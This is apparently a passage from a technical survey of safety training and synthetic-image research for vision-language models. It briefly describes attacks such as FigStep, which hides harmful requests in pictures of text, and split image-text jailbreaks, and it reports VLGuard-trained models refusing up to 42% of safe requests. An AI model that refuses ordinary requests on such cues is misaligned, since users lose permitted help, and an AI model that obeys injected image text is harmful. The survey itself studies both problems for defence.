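SFT did clearly better than PPO on images like those in training, with a mean of 0.977 against 0.903. PPO did better on both outside collections and kept most of the model's general ability, while SFT made the model worse on SMID than before training. These results are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than they seem, because SFT and DPO had to imitate one rigid template, whereas PPO worked with the model's own full answers. A fairer comparison would run SFT on the correct answers that the PPO model wrote.

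PPO also doubled the false alarm rate on ordinary photographs, from 3.8% to 7.8%. Before training, LLaVA was right about only 26% of the images when the question described an acceptable use, such as showing a flag in a documentary about extremism. The training data would not improve this, because it contains no disputed symbol in an acceptable setting.

### From VLGuard to Multi-Image Safety

Unnecessary refusals are the best-known drawback of safety fine-tuning. VLGuard, a widely used training set from 2024, combines about 2,000 unsafe examples with 1,000 harmless ones, and most of its answers to the unsafe examples are short refusals that begin with an apology. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, both from 2024, on VLGuard. On FigStep, a test that hides harmful requests in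 pictures of text, attack success fell from 58.5% to zero for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 38.8% to zero for InternVL2.5-8B.

The same models did much worse on MSSBench, which pairs one innocent request with two pictures, one of which makes the request dangerous. The model should help in the safe situation and warn in the dangerous one. Ding's team also tried a version of VLGuard in which a larger model replaced the stock refusals with answers that explain the danger.

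| Share of correct responses (%) | Qwen2-VL, safe | Qwen2-VL, dangerous | InternVL2.5, safe | InternVL2.5, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.2 | 5.0 | 99.7 | 3.0 |
| VLGuard | 64.4 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| VLGuard with reasoned answers | 91.2 | 23.0 | 88.3 | 35.4 |

The researchers conclude that VLGuard taught the models to refuse requests with pictures in general. Qwen2-VL refused 42% of the safe requests when the picture was replaced with a blank white one, and 18% when there was no picture. The models also learned to tell the situations apart to some extent. A model that ignored the picture would respond the same way in both situations, so its two scores would add up to 100. After VLGuard they add up to 126 for Qwen2-VL and 124 for InternVL2.5. With reasoned answers the sums are 114 and 124, so the reasoned answers made the models refuse less but no better at telling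 the situations apart.

Training with the reasoned answers did preserve general ability. On a test with several images per question, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.9% to 45.8% after ordinary VLGuard training, but only to 61.8% with the reasoned answers.

Ding and colleagues therefore changed the images as well as the answers. In their Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), each example has a request and two pictures, and the model has to connect them to see the harm. A camera and a bedroom, for instance, are innocent separately but can together suggest secret filming. To make an example:

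1. A language model writes a harmful request about two objects, replaces their names with references to the pictures, and softens the wording.
2. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the two objects, then draws them again from improved prompts.
3. Human experts and GPT-4o filter the results and sort them into training and test sets.
4. InternVL2.5-78B writes the training answers, which describe the pictures, work out the intent and then respond safely.

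The researchers added 500 ordinary questions to the 4,000 training examples. Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on this mixture greatly reduced attack success on several safety tests and raised average accuracy on five general tests by 0.83%. The loss of general ability seen with VLGuard is therefore avoidable, at least for this model.

The pictures generated for the training set all accompany harmful requests, so a model could learn the shortcut of treating a generated look as a sign of a harmful request. MIS has 100 test cases with real photographs, which help to check for this, but generated pictures with harmless requests would test it more directly.

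### Separating the prompt from the training

Safety studies often both add rules to the prompt and train the model, and most of the safety gain may come from the rules. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) reported enough detail in *Seeing Through Conflicts* to separate the two effects. They trained Qwen3-VL to give the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, priority over the user's requests.

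Their data contains nothing harmful. They started from VerIH, a text dataset of 7,192 examples, each with a system instruction and a user request. Half of the requests are compatible with the instruction and half conflict with it. For example, the instruction might require exactly three paragraphs and the request something else. A program checks whether the answer follows whichever of the two should take priority, so training needs neither human ratings nor a learned scorer. The researchers used a program to typeset the requests as images of plain black text, so the images are synthetic but did not come from an image generator. They then trained on these images with GRPO for about 600 steps on four processors.

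The test used real memes paired with harmful or harmless requests. Every trained version also had a prompt containing the rules, which were to refuse harmful requests and to treat text inside an image as coming from the user.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on memes | Attack success | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, no training | 15.23% | 92.43% |
| Rules only | 0.40% | 97.47% |
| Rules, trained on text | 0.02% | 91.18% |
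| Rules, trained on images | 0.00% | 97.42% |
| Rules, trained on both | 0.02% | 98.96% |

The rules alone removed 14.83 of the 15.23 points, and training removed at most the last 0.40. That 0.40 is uncertain because a language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's on only 80% of a sample. The comparison did not include a trained model without the rules, so it cannot show whether training alone would have protected the model on memes. Training on text alone lowered helpfulness by 6 points, but training on both text and images avoided this loss.

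Training did far more against requests split between the image and the text. For these requests, the rules lowered attack success on the 8-billion-parameter model only from 13.2% to 11.4%, while training on both kinds of input lowered it to 4.4%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the rules lowered it from 29.0% to 27.0%, and training lowered it to 5.4%. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on image requests compatible with the system instruction, attack success was still 22.6%, so the gain came largely from training on requests that conflicted with the instruction rather than from training on reading text in images.

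The success rate of attacks on agents that operate websites also fell, from 26.0% to 23.2% with the rules and to 18.0% with training. The trade-off was a 3.5-point drop for the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in text. A developer whose problem resembles the memes can probably use the prompt alone, without training.

### Three models that learned to detect synthetic images

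Prompting alone is less likely to be enough when a model has to recognise synthetic images, since Qwen3-VL and competing models missed most of the fakes in Tan and colleagues' test. Three related projects show how labelled data can help.

In *Spot the Fake* (2025), Wen, Ye and colleagues built FakeVLM by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on FakeClue, their dataset of more than 100,000 real and synthetic images, including people, animals, documents and satellite views. They gave three open models each image with its real or synthetic label, had them describe the visible evidence, and used one of them to merge the descriptions. FakeVLM learned to give a verdict with an explanation of this kind. It scored 84.3% on LOKI, an external test, compared with 81.6% for the same model trained with a plain classifier on top and 80.1% for people.

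In *Fake-HR1*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain its verdicts only when an explanation is useful. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 1.83 million images labelled with verdicts alone and 94,000 FakeClue images with explanations. The model then classified almost every real image correctly but still called 43% of the synthetic ones real. Next, they applied a form of GRPO to 15,712 FakeClue images, after dropping those that the model classified correctly in all five attempts. The correct verdict made up 80% of the reward, and the rest was for following the format and for skipping the explanation when the question was simple. The two stages took 60 hours on 32 processors.

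In *FakeVLM-R1*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a successor to FakeVLM from Qwen2.5-VL and a smaller dataset, FakeClue++, with 50,000 images. They put much more effort into annotating the real photographs. Gemini drafted notes on why a real picture looks the way it does, such as a background blurred by the lens or shadows that fit a single light source, and experts corrected the notes. After supervised training, they trained the model with GRPO, which required it to give a reason for its verdict for each clue and then describe what the clue would look like if the verdict were wrong.

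| Model | Test images | Real images correct (%) | Synthetic images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | DMimage | 98.2 | 89.7 |
| FakeVLM | FakeClue++ | 54.8 | 99.3 |
| Fake-HR1, supervised stage only | FakeClue | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Fake-HR1, complete | FakeClue | 91.7 | 84.2 |
| FakeVLM-R1, supervised stage only | FakeClue++ | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| FakeVLM-R1, complete | FakeClue++ | 95.9 | 95.2 |
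| FakeVLM-R1, complete | DMimage | 98.4 | 94.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved the balance between the two kinds of error in both newer models. In Fake-HR1, it may have partly compensated for a weak supervised stage. Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate one-twentieth of FakeVLM's. With supervised training alone, FakeVLM scored 98.6% on the FakeClue test, against 86.9% for the complete Fake-HR1, though FakeVLM also trained on an image source that Jiang's team left out. Written reasoning did not help Fake-HR1, whose overall accuracy was 86.0% with questions that ask for reasons and 86.9% with simple ones.

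In FakeVLM-R1, most of the improvement came from the supervised stage, which raised the share of synthetic images detected from 26.6% to 88.0%. Adding GRPO without the two-sided argument gave 89.0% accuracy on real images and 94.3% on synthetic ones. Adding the two-sided argument mainly reduced false alarms, from 11.0% to 4.1%.

FakeVLM's false alarm rate depends heavily on where the photographs come from. It labels 45% of real photographs as fake on FakeClue++ but under 2% on DMimage. DMimage takes its photographs from research collections such as ImageNet, which also supplied many of the real images in FakeVLM's training. FakeClue++ adds pictures from social media and photography sites, so FakeVLM-R1 was trained and tested on the same kinds of photograph. On DMimage, the two models are almost equal on real images, and FakeVLM-R1 leads by 5 points on synthetic ones.

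Compression also remains a problem. When Zhu and colleagues saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 70, FakeVLM-R1's accuracy on synthetic images fell to about 75%, a relative drop of 21%. Detectors often fail on images from new generators, too.

### What false alarms mean in use

Test sets usually contain about as many synthetic images as real ones, while a platform may receive very few. Suppose that 2% of uploads are synthetic and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Of 10,000 uploads, 200 are synthetic, and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 real ones. Only 190 of its 680 flags, or 28%, are correct. In general, with a share $p$ of synthetic images, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct flags is

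$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

If FakeVLM-R1 and FakeVLM were as accurate as they were on FakeClue++, 32% of FakeVLM-R1's flags would be correct, compared with 4% of FakeVLM's, even though FakeVLM catches more of the fakes. In the example, catching every synthetic image would raise the share of correct flags only from 28% to 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.2% would raise it to 91%. Adding varied real photographs that look suspicious to the training data therefore helps more than adding more fakes. Confirming such a low false-alarm rate also takes a large test set, because 0.2% of the 2,000 real images in the FakeClue++ test is only four images.

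The same calculation changes how Qu's three methods compare. If 2% of uploads were unsafe and the rest resembled ImageNet photographs, half of the images the SFT model flagged would be unsafe, but only 19% of those the PPO model flagged.

### Balanced scenes that improve results on photographs

Synthetic images can also teach skills unrelated to whether an image is synthetic. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which of nine regions of a picture contains an object. Before training, the models had strong positional biases. LLaVA-NeXT did well only in the upper regions, and CLIP always answered "center".

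A program drew the training images. Each shows one coloured shape on a black background, and the shapes appear in every position equally often. The labels are exact because the program placed the shapes. The researchers compared training on 1,296 of these scenes with training on an equally large, balanced set of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and with training on all the suitable COCO training questions. The table gives accuracy on separate COCO photographs, where guessing would score about 11%.

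| Model | Before training | 1,296 drawn scenes | 1,296 balanced photographs | 161,086 unbalanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30% | 43% | 67% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 45% | 65% | 64% | 26% |
| Molmo 7B | 37% | 58% | 45% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39% | 60% | 61% | 20% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

The drawn scenes helped all four models that answer in text, and about 130 of them were enough for most of the gain. The collapse in the last column is weak evidence against photographs because the researchers kept the same training settings for a set 124 times as large, and LLaVA-NeXT ended up producing empty answers, which suggests that training went wrong. Compared with the balanced photographs, the drawn scenes worked clearly better for Molmo, clearly worse for LLaVA-NeXT and about as well for the other two. Balance therefore seems to matter more than whether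 the images are synthetic.

Adding other shapes to each scene helped some models but not others. Three extra shapes raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs from 42% to 54%, and five raised Molmo's from 57% to 65%, but neither number helped Qwen2-VL or LLaVA-OneVision. Rizzoli and colleagues tested only this one skill, and their flat shapes lack the textures and errors of an image generator's output, so the results do not show that training on generated images would transfer as well.

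After training on the drawn scenes, CLIP correctly located every shape in the synthetic test, but its score on photographs stayed at 22%.

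## Contrastive training on matched images

CLIP's training on drawn scenes may have failed to help with photographs because nothing in it connected the two kinds of picture. Contrastive training can connect them by pairing two images in its loss, instead of an image and a caption. The encoder learns to give a photograph and its synthetic match similar vectors if the trainer marks them as belonging together, or to separate them if the trainer marks them as different.

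### One vector or two

The trainer first has to choose whether matched images should get similar or different vectors, because similar vectors suit understanding synthetic images and different ones suit detecting them.

One vector cannot fully serve both aims. If the two images have identical vectors, every later component receives identical input, and no classifier can beat a coin toss on the pair. If the vectors differ, their similarities to captions will usually differ too. The best compromise is to store the image's origin in a direction at right angles to the captions' vectors, where it adds nothing to the match. But CLIP's similarity also depends on the length of the whole vector, so even this has a price. Let the photograph have a vector $u$ of length 1, and let its synthetic match have the same vector plus an origin component of length $a$, at right angles to $u$ and to the caption's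 vector $t$, also of length 1. The synthetic image's similarity to the caption is then

$$\frac{u \cdot t}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

With $a = 0.2$, a similarity of 0.30 falls to 0.294. The synthetic image's best caption stays the same, because its similarities to all captions shrink by the same factor. But a search that starts from the caption now always ranks the photograph above the synthetic image, with odds of about 1.8 to 1 at CLIP's temperature of 0.01.

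The encoder can avoid this conflict if its shared layers feed two small output layers, one trained to give matched images the same vector and the other trained to tell them apart. This works only if the shared layers keep the traces left by image generation. Training them for the first output alone may remove those traces, so it is safer to freeze them or to train both outputs together. The linear classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on frozen encoders are in effect the second output. The design is plausible, but none of the studies below tests it by training both outputs on the same matched pairs.

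### Search models that favour synthetic images

An encoder can treat photographs and AI-generated images differently without being trained to. Xu, Hou and colleagues showed this for image search in *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2024). They used Flickr30k and COCO, where each photograph has five captions. GPT-3.5 merged the captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion XL generated several images from it using different random seeds. The researchers kept the image closest to the photograph according to an open CLIP model. This procedure raised the mean similarity between photograph and match to 0.65, from 0.53 when they generated one image from one caption.

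Five people then judged which image of each pair was more relevant to a caption. For Flickr30k, they chose the photograph in 46.25% of cases, the synthetic image in 13.75% and neither in 40%. The split for COCO was almost the same. A search model that matched these judgments would rank the photographs somewhat higher.

The study measured rankings with NDCG@k, a score that rises the higher the correct image stands among the first $k$ results. The researchers computed it once with the photographs as the correct answers and once with the synthetic images, and compared the two with a relative difference:

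$$\Delta = \frac{2\,(M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{AI}})}{M_{\text{real}} + M_{\text{AI}}} \times 100\%.$$

If a model scores 20 for photographs and 25 for synthetic images, the difference is $2 \times (-5)/45$, or about −22%. Negative values mean that synthetic images rank higher, and the scale runs from −200% to +200%. The table gives the results for six models from 2021 and 2022. Some are dual encoders, which compute the image and caption vectors separately, as CLIP does. The others are fusion models, which process image and caption together.

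| Model | Type | Flickr30k, NDCG@1 | Flickr30k, NDCG@5 | COCO, NDCG@1 | COCO, NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | Dual encoder | −17.81 | −8.05 | −13.53 | −2.22 |
| NAAF | Fusion | −23.57 | −7.86 | −1.13 | +0.62 |
| FLAVA | Dual encoder | −148.85 | −72.44 | −72.81 | −29.00 |
| ALIGN | Dual encoder | −14.60 | −4.59 | −12.41 | −4.63 |
| BEiT-3 | Dual encoder | −0.72 | −1.41 | +0.62 | −3.01 |
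| ViLT | Fusion | −13.38 | −1.69 | −11.51 | −4.32 |

Most of the models favoured synthetic images, especially as the top result, which users are most likely to click. The size of the bias varied widely. FLAVA ranked the right photograph first for 8.9% of Flickr30k captions and its synthetic match first for 61.3%, while BEiT-3 was almost neutral. The bias is therefore common in these older models but not inevitable, so a developer should measure it in a current model before trying to remove it.

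Training on synthetic images made the bias worse. Xu and colleagues trained VSE on versions of Flickr30k, replacing between none and all of the photographs with their synthetic matches. As the synthetic share grew, the model ranked synthetic images higher and its performance on photographs gradually declined. The same happened on COCO, which the model had not trained on. The researchers warn of a vicious circle in which synthetic images rank higher, reach more people, end up in more training data and then rank higher still. The experiment tested only the last step, from more synthetic training data to higher ranking. Each synthetic image also replaced a photograph, so the experiment can't show whether the decline came from adding synthetic images or from losing photographs.

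### The debiasing loss

To counter the bias, Xu and colleagues gave the model both images for every caption. Write $R(C_i, I)$ for the relevance score that the model gives image $I$ for caption $C_i$. With $I_i^r$ for the photograph and $I_i^g$ for its synthetic match, the synthetic image's advantage is

$$\Delta s_i = R(C_i, I_i^g) - R(C_i, I_i^r).$$

If the photograph scores 0.31 and the synthetic image 0.34, the advantage is 0.03. The training minimises

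$$\sum_{i \in A} L(s_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \in B} \Delta s_i.$$

The first sum is the ordinary search loss over the whole training set $A$, where $s_i$ is the model's score and $y_i$ is the correct label. It preserves the model's ability to match captions to photographs. The second sum covers only a set $B$ of biased triples, each containing a caption, a photograph and a synthetic image that scores higher than the photograph. It lowers the synthetic image's score and raises the photograph's. Each biased triple enters $B$ with probability $\beta$, which the trainer sets. A triple in which the photograph scores 0.33 and the synthetic image scores 0.30 never enters $B$, because the photograph already scores higher.

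The table shows the relative difference in NDCG@1 for VSE after training on Flickr30k, and its NDCG@1 in a search among photographs alone.

| Share of biased triples sampled ($\beta$) | Flickr30k, difference | COCO, difference | Flickr30k, photographs only | COCO, photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | −10.35 | −13.53 | 30.57 | 18.50 |
| 50% | −1.41 | −1.38 | 33.44 | 21.09 |
| 60% | +31.42 | +45.35 | 33.15 | 21.48 |
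| 80% | +91.71 | +114.63 | 33.12 | 20.52 |
| 100% | +129.20 | +154.43 | 33.20 | 20.01 |

Sampling half of the biased triples nearly removed the bias. Sampling all of them overcorrected, producing a difference of +129.20, which means photographs scored between four and five times as high as synthetic images. The results are also sensitive to $\beta$, since raising it from 50% to 60% moved the Flickr30k result by 33 points.

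The form of the loss probably explains the overshoot. The second sum only pushes synthetic images down and never pulls them back up when the photograph is ahead. Minimising the square of $\Delta s_i$ over all triples would push in both directions and weaken as the gap closed, but the study didn't try this. An average near zero could also hide large advantages for the photograph in some pairs and for the synthetic image in others, so a trainer who wants equal treatment should check the spread of $\Delta s_i$ as well as its mean.

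Search among photographs improved at every setting. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic images acting as hard negatives, wrong answers so close to the right one that the model has to learn finer distinctions. But the "wrong" image here shows nearly the same scene, so the model may well be learning to tell whether an image is real or synthetic. At high values of $\beta$, the method trains the encoder to separate real and synthetic images, although it was meant to make the encoder treat them equally.

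The researchers also looked for the cause of the bias. For each synthetic image, they subtracted the original model's vector from the debiased model's vector to find how debiasing had changed it. The change was similar across images with very different content, which suggests that a shared component raises the scores of synthetic images. They then added the reverse of this change to the vectors of photographs in the original model, and the relative difference moved from −10.35 to +17.85. However, the change came from training that lowered scores, so its reverse would be expected to raise the score of almost any image. The experiment therefore shows that a direction that raises scores exists, but not that it explains why synthetic images score higher.

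### GMAIL

Mo and Yun (2025), in *GMAIL*, had a different aim: they wanted to use synthetic images as cheap training data for models that will later see photographs. Their method treats generated images as a separate kind of input, with an encoder of its own:

1. Generate an image for each caption in a collection of photographs. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v2, which took five GPU-days for COCO's 560,000 captions.
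2. Make two copies of CLIP's image encoder. Freeze one, $f_r$, for photographs, and add small trainable matrices to the other, $f_g$, for generated images.
3. Train $f_g$ until it gives each generated image nearly the same vector that $f_r$ gives the matching photograph.
4. Train a captioning model or chatbot on generated images that have passed through $f_g$.
5. In use, pass photographs through $f_r$.

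The alignment in the third step uses the CLIP loss over images, $L_I$, with photographs in place of captions and an average over the batch in place of the sum. The similarity $s_{ik}$ is the cosine between $f_g$'s vector for generated image $i$ and $f_r$'s vector for photograph $k$, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The paper's algorithm gives the loss in this form, but an equation in its main text also weights each pair by its similarity. On 1,000 COCO pairs, alignment raised the mean similarity between a photograph and its match from 0.52 to 0.89.

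Mo and Yun give two reasons for using two encoders. If a single encoder has to match both images to the same caption, it may rely on artefacts of the generator, which would harm its performance on photographs. It may also collapse and give every image the same vector. The first reason is better, because a contrastive loss already penalises collapse. An encoder with constant output does no better than chance at picking the right match from the batch.

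GMAIL improved CLIP on several tests with photographs. The share of Flickr30k captions for which CLIP ranked the right photograph first rose from 24.7% to 30.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.5% to 77.7%. The Flickr30k figure reached 34.9% when the researchers used more training data, generating images for 12 million captions instead of COCO's. GMAIL also raised LLaVA's accuracy on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, from 44.7% to 48.3%.

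The captioning experiment separates the effect of alignment from that of extra training, which comparisons with the original CLIP don't do. It used ClipCap, a captioning model built on CLIP, and CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match ones written by people.

| Training images | Alignment | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 108.35 |
| Synthetic | No | 115.35 |
| Synthetic | Yes | 119.53 |
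| Photographs | No | 119.78 |
| Photographs | Yes | 119.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic images accounts for 7.0 of the 11.2 points gained, and alignment for the other 4.2. The gain from alignment was about the same when the researchers kept the number of training steps equal, and when they used FLUX, a newer generator. But training on photographs without alignment did as well as GMAIL, and alignment needs a photograph for every generated image, so a developer who has those photographs could simply train on them. GMAIL would need fewer photographs if an encoder aligned on a small set of pairs also worked for generated images without a matching photograph, but these experiments did not test that.

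GMAIL also does not help a model that receives images of unknown origin, because the system needs a detector to choose the encoder for each image. All the tests used photographs, so the study does not show whether GMAIL improves the understanding of synthetic images in use.

### Moving unsafe images towards safe ones

The same technique can make an encoder treat a violent or sexual image like a harmless one. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023) did this with ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 groups of four items: a photograph from COCO, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe image. A language model wrote the unsafe captions in 20 categories, such as violence, nudity and drug use, and an image generator made the unsafe images. GPT-3.5 classified 79% of the generated captions as unsafe, so up to about a fifth of the groups may contain no real contrast between safe and unsafe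 content.

Training starts from CLIP and keeps a frozen copy of it. Let $V$ and $T$ be the image and text encoders in training, and $V_0$ and $T_0$ the frozen ones. For a safe image $v_i$ with caption $t_i$, and their unsafe versions $v_i^*$ and $t_i^*$, the simplest of the four losses is

$$L_{\text{redir}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos\big(T(t_i^*), T_0(t_i)\big) + \cos\big(V(v_i^*), V_0(v_i)\big)\right].$$

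One redirection loss moves the embedding of each unsafe caption or image to where the original CLIP put the safe version. A second uses the CLIP loss to match unsafe captions with safe photographs and unsafe images with safe captions. Two preservation losses keep the embeddings of safe images and captions where they were. All the targets come from a frozen copy of the original CLIP, so a chatbot or image generator built on that model can use the new encoders without retraining.

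The researchers tested Safe-CLIP by using unsafe captions to search a mix of harmless real images and 1,000 unsafe ones. When the unsafe images came from NudeNet's training data, the share of searches with an unsafe top result fell from 57.1% with CLIP to 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. When they came from SMID, which covers a wider range of harm, it fell from 47.8% to 16.7%. When LLaVA described the unsafe NudeNet images, 62.6% of its descriptions were unsafe with the original encoder and 26.7% with Safe-CLIP's. However, given an unsafe caption and a choice of safe and unsafe images, Safe-CLIP ranked the matching safe photograph first only 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for CLIP.

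The method also damaged the encoder's general ability. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues measured the damage in *SafeR-CLIP* (2026) and traced much of it to Safe-CLIP's choice of targets. In one ViSU group, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and its safe counterpart describes a cake on a table next to fruit. The similarity between them is only 0.46, while another caption in the dataset, about a child at a table with some food, has a similarity of 0.67 to the unsafe one. Safe-CLIP still pulls the unsafe caption towards the cake, and if the closer caption is in the same batch, the contrastive loss pushes it away as a wrong answer.

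SafeR-CLIP changes three things. Before training, it finds the most similar safe caption in the whole dataset for each unsafe caption, using the frozen text encoder, and takes that caption and its photograph as the new targets. It also replaces the batch of wrong answers with a single one, the unsafe counterpart. With $\hat t_i$ for the chosen safe caption, the loss for images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\exp\left[\cos\big(V(v_i^*), T_0(t_i^*)\big)-\cos\big(V(v_i^*), T_0(\hat t_i)\big)\right]\right).$$

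If an unsafe image has a similarity of 0.30 to its unsafe caption and 0.20 to the safe one, the loss is 0.74. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.64. The change is small because this loss has no temperature to magnify the difference between the similarities, so training keeps widening the gap after the safe caption becomes the more similar one. Training begins with the most similar pairs and adds the harder ones in the second and third epochs (passes through the data), so that the largest shifts come last.

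Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP under their own settings, so its figures differ from those in the original study. They also built a test, NSFWCaps, whose safe and unsafe captions are closer to each other in meaning than ViSU's. The table gives average accuracy on 11 image classification tests, the share of unsafe captions for which the model ranked the matching safe photograph first, and the share of LLaVA's descriptions of NudeNet images that were unsafe.

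| Encoder | General accuracy (%) | Redirection, ViSU (%) | Redirection, NSFWCaps (%) | Unsafe descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 75.5 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 66.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 14.5 | 35.4 | 31.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 27.9 | 79.5 | 25.4 |

The second row is the most useful for judging the drop in general accuracy. Fine-tuning on ViSU's safe pairs alone, without redirection, lowered accuracy by 7 points. Redirection lowered it by another 15 points in Safe-CLIP and another 7 in SafeR-CLIP, so choosing nearby targets and changing the loss function together roughly halved the drop from redirection. SafeR-CLIP still ended 14 points below the original CLIP, which is a large drop for an encoder that other systems will rely on for all their visual input. The jump on NSFWCaps is also partly due to the test's design,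 since closely matched captions suit a method that looks for close matches.

### Losing the ability to recognise harm

Safe-CLIP is meant to make the encoder ignore unsafe content, but a moderation system needs an encoder that registers it. Giving a photograph of an assault the vector of a harmless street scene protects a user from a disturbing caption, but it also keeps a moderator who relies on the same encoder from detecting the assault. Redirection also makes the vectors of safe and unsafe images more similar, which Helbling and colleagues linked to errors in LLaVA.

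Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on Safe-CLIP, raised this objection in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*. They used unsafe captions to search a collection of unsafe images and counted how often the right image came first. It did so 73.1% of the time with CLIP and 58.0% with Safe-CLIP. Safe-CLIP had therefore lost some, but far from all, of its ability to tell unsafe images apart. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on each encoder's vectors and compare how well the classifiers recognise unsafe images.

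Their alternative, HySAC, keeps the information and puts it in a place of its own. It uses hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. General items fit near the centre and specific ones further out. HySAC treats an unsafe image as a specific version of a safe one and arranges the four kinds of item by distance: safe captions, safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images. Contrastive losses keep matching items aligned. A further loss gives each general item a cone that opens outwards and penalises the more specific item for lying outside it:

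$$\max(0,\ \phi - \eta\,\omega).$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the cone's axis and the specific item, $\omega$ is the angle from the axis to the cone's edge, and $\eta$ adjusts how strict the limit is. The loss is zero for anything inside the adjusted cone. As a result, an item's direction from the centre mostly encodes its subject, and its distance encodes its safety. The system can return a safe result for an unsafe query by moving the query towards the centre before searching, or find the unsafe image itself by searching further out.

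HySAC ranked the right unsafe image first for 81.4% of unsafe captions. In redirection, it ranked the matching safe photograph first 30.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. Part of this advantage comes from moving the query, which Safe-CLIP doesn't do. Without the loss that places unsafe items inside the cones of safe ones, HySAC's redirection rate was 1.4%.

The distance from the centre can also serve as a classifier. On a mixed set of 442 safe and unsafe images, HySAC missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. If 2% of a platform's uploads were unsafe, only about one flag in ten would be correct at those rates. These error rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 78.9%, because they imply about 88% on a balanced set. Hyperbolic vectors also don't yet work with downstream applications, as Yousaf and colleagues point out.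 For now, it is easier for a developer to keep two encoders, a redirected one for search or captioning and the original for moderation.

All three methods train on ViSU, where every safe image is a photograph and every unsafe image is synthetic, so an encoder could learn to redirect any image that looks AI-generated. Results on real unsafe images show that the encoders must have learned more than this. But none of the studies reports what happens to harmless synthetic images, which the encoder might wrongly move towards some other scene or, in HySAC's case, place among the unsafe ones.

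### Hard negatives and faulty ones

A hard negative makes a model attend to one detail by changing that detail and leaving the rest alone. The difficulty is to produce hard negatives in bulk, because image generators often change too much, or fail to make the intended change. Li and Li (2025) worked on both problems in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*. Compositional understanding is the ability to tell apart scenes built from similar elements, such as two people carrying surfboards on a beach and two people carrying shovels there. Their method, SPARCL, works as follows:

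1. A language model rewrites each COCO caption twice. One version changes a word or phrase so that the caption no longer fits the photograph (the negative), and the other keeps the meaning (the positive).
2. A fast image generator draws both versions. To keep the rest of the scene similar, the researchers insert the photograph's CLIP vector into the unused positions of the prompt.
3. A style transfer program adjusts the new images to resemble the photograph in colour and texture.
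4. CLIP trains on the real pairs and the two kinds of synthetic pair together.

Some images still come out wrong. A supposed negative may fit the original caption, or a supposed positive may contain something the caption doesn't mention. SPARCL deals with these cases through a margin loss. For a given image, let $d$ be its similarity to a matching caption minus its similarity to a non-matching one. The loss is $\max(0, m - d)$, so it vanishes once the matching caption leads by the margin $m$. SPARCL makes the margin depend on $d$. The trainer sets a base margin $m_0$, a negative cutoff $\beta$ and a scaling factor $\gamma$. When $d$ lies between $\beta$ and $m_0$, the loss works out as

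$$(m_0 - d)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\, m_0}{m_0 - \beta}\right),$$

and outside that range it is zero. As an invented example, take $m_0 = 0.10$, $\beta = -0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. When the matching caption leads by 0.12, the loss is zero because the model has already learned the distinction. A lead of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.06, and a deficit of 0.05 gives 0.19. At a deficit of 0.15, the loss drops back to zero, because the method assumes that such a bad result means a faulty pair.

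But a large deficit can also mean that the pair is correct and the model is badly wrong, in which case the rule discards the examples the model would learn most from. This is a serious risk for unsafe images, because trainers most want to correct the harms that a model misjudges most confidently. People could check a sample of the discarded pairs to see how often this happens.

Li and Li tested each part of the method on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The table gives the average accuracy on four tests of compositional understanding.

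| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 69.33 |
| With synthetic images | 69.79 |
| With synthetic captions | 73.99 |
| With both | 74.51 |
| With both, and images made to resemble the photographs | 75.58 |
| The same, with a fixed margin | 76.97 |
| The same, with the adaptive margin | 77.38 |

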